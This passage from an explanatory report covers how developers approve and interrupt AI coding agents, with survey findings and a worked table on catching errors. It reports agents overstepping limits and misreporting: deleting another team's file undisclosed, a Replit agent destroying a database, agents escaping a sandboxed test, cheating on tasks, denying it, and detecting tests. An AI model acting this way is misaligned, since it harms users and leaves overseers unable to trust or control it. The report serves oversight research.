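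People who had experienced an agent failure thought that kind of failure was less serious and easier to notice than people who had not, and they were more willing to keep delegating. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a known pattern in risky choices: people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have experienced. Selection could also explain the difference, because someone whose database an agent destroyed may have stopped using agents and so would not be in a survey of heavy users.

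When asked how they would work differently afterwards, people most often said they would change the agent's instructions (36% of the long-term remedies). They tended to restrict the agent's permissions after it had overstepped its authority, and to check more by hand after it had misreported its work. One participant started routinely reading the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

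Changing the instructions makes sense when an agent has misunderstood the job, and it may work better than it used to. Over the 18 months of posts, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures. But the Replit agent ignored a clear instruction, so people need more than instructions to prevent seriously harmful actions.

### Approving actions without a close look

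Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, which gives a person the chance to stop a bad action. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says that people stop paying close attention after approving many requests. The acceptance rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly careful user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% of the requested actions were harmless.

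Deciding whether an action is harmless can take some thought. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The deletion would have looked reasonable to anyone who did not check whose job it was.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the finished code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

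Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Careless approval could also cause some of the problems people knew about. In the Berlin control-room experiments, too, a warning alone did little to prepare people for a missed fault.

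The survey gives little support to the idea that developers were reasonably approving actions quickly because the agent could do no damage, for example when it worked on a copy of the data. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved more actions without a close look, but were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more careless approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

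Developers who read the "diff", a line-by-line display of what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. This may simply be because careful people are more likely to read diffs. All the answers were self-reported, so they could understate how much people approve without looking.

Supervising agents is also demanding. Although 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Asking these developers to check everything closely is therefore unlikely to work.

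### What experience changes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to compare new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and half of them lasted less than about 45 seconds.

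Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Some increase would be likely anyway, because users who no longer approve each step can give feedback only by interrupting.

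The records also don't show which interruptions were right. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 turns go wrong, and a new user interrupts 30 of these and 20 of the turns that were going well. That is 50 interruptions, or 5% of all turns. At least three different changes could then explain the rise to 9%.

| Per 1,000 turns | New user | Better discernment | More scepticism | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
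| Turns that go wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 | 244 |
| Bad turns interrupted | 30 | 70 | 45 | 73 |
| Good turns interrupted | 20 | 20 | 45 | 17 |
| All interruptions | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Bad turns missed | 70 | 30 | 55 | 171 |
| d′ | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last three columns have the same number of interruptions, but missed failures range from 30 to 171. In the last column, the user has the same skill and habits as the new user, but the agent gets harder work and fails more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on more challenging tasks.

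Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than spotting an error. In Anthropic's classification, users gave the agent missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

Results inside Anthropic are more encouraging. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, better models could explain both changes even if employees got no better at spotting mistakes. The data also cover late 2025 and early 2026 and mostly concern software, which people can test before they release it. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving each step to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing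 it.

### How often agents cheat

Agents sometimes take a forbidden or dishonest shortcut to make a task appear successful, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published how often different models did this in its tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated work environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

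| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for individual models are imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be well above or below those of the models next to it in the table. The scenarios also deliberately give agents a chance to cheat, which many everyday tasks do not.

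Even so, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's warning that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If each model had 20 chances a day and cheated as often as it did in the tests, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every six days and Gemini 3.8 Flash 12 or 13 times a day.

A supervisor would soon learn to distrust the second agent but could easily miss the first agent's rare cheating. The first agent would still be the better choice. Over 250 working days, it would cheat about 40 times, and a supervisor who caught only a fifth of these cheats would miss 32. The second agent would cheat 3,140 times, and a supervisor who caught 90% of these would miss 314.

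Asking the agent whether it cheated is a weak check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. According to CyberScoop, less than half described the rule-breaking as wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models were not more likely to cheat, and the researchers attributed the behaviour to how developers train models.

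Agents have also behaved this way outside tests of honesty. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has catalogued 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to hide something, according to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to stay isolated during an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. At ten seconds per message, one person would need more than 190 hours to read them all.

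Agents may also be getting harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check this reasoning for signs of trouble, either themselves or with software. Transformer reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak said he was "deeply worried" that this method was becoming less effective. The model could also detect when it was being tested. An agent that can do this might behave better in a test than at work, which is another reason not to treat low cheating rates as a guarantee.

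### Measuring whether supervisors catch errors

Surveys show what people say they check, and usage records show when they step in. Neither measures the share of an agent's correct actions that people accept or the share of its incorrect actions that they stop.

Experiments with AI coding tools give some reason to doubt people's impressions of their own work with AI. Wu and colleagues cite one in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than others but were more likely to believe it was secure. In another, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster, but they had taken 19% longer. These experiments don't show how well a supervisor would catch a bad action by an agent, because they tested people's judgement of their own work.

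A direct experiment could have developers supervise agents on realistic jobs in which the researchers know which actions are harmful. Some developers would first practise with examples of agents overstepping their instructions, misreporting their work and deleting the wrong thing, while the others would receive only a written warning. The test would include new kinds of failure, because the control-room experiments found that practice with one kind did little to help people with another. It should also record whether attempts to stop the agent succeeded in time, so that a broken stop button does not count as poor judgement.

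Companies could learn something with less effort from sessions they already have. With users' permission, experts could review a sample of interruptions and a sample of turns that nobody interrupted, and decide which ones had needed a person to step in. The second sample is essential because only it can contain the failures that people missed.
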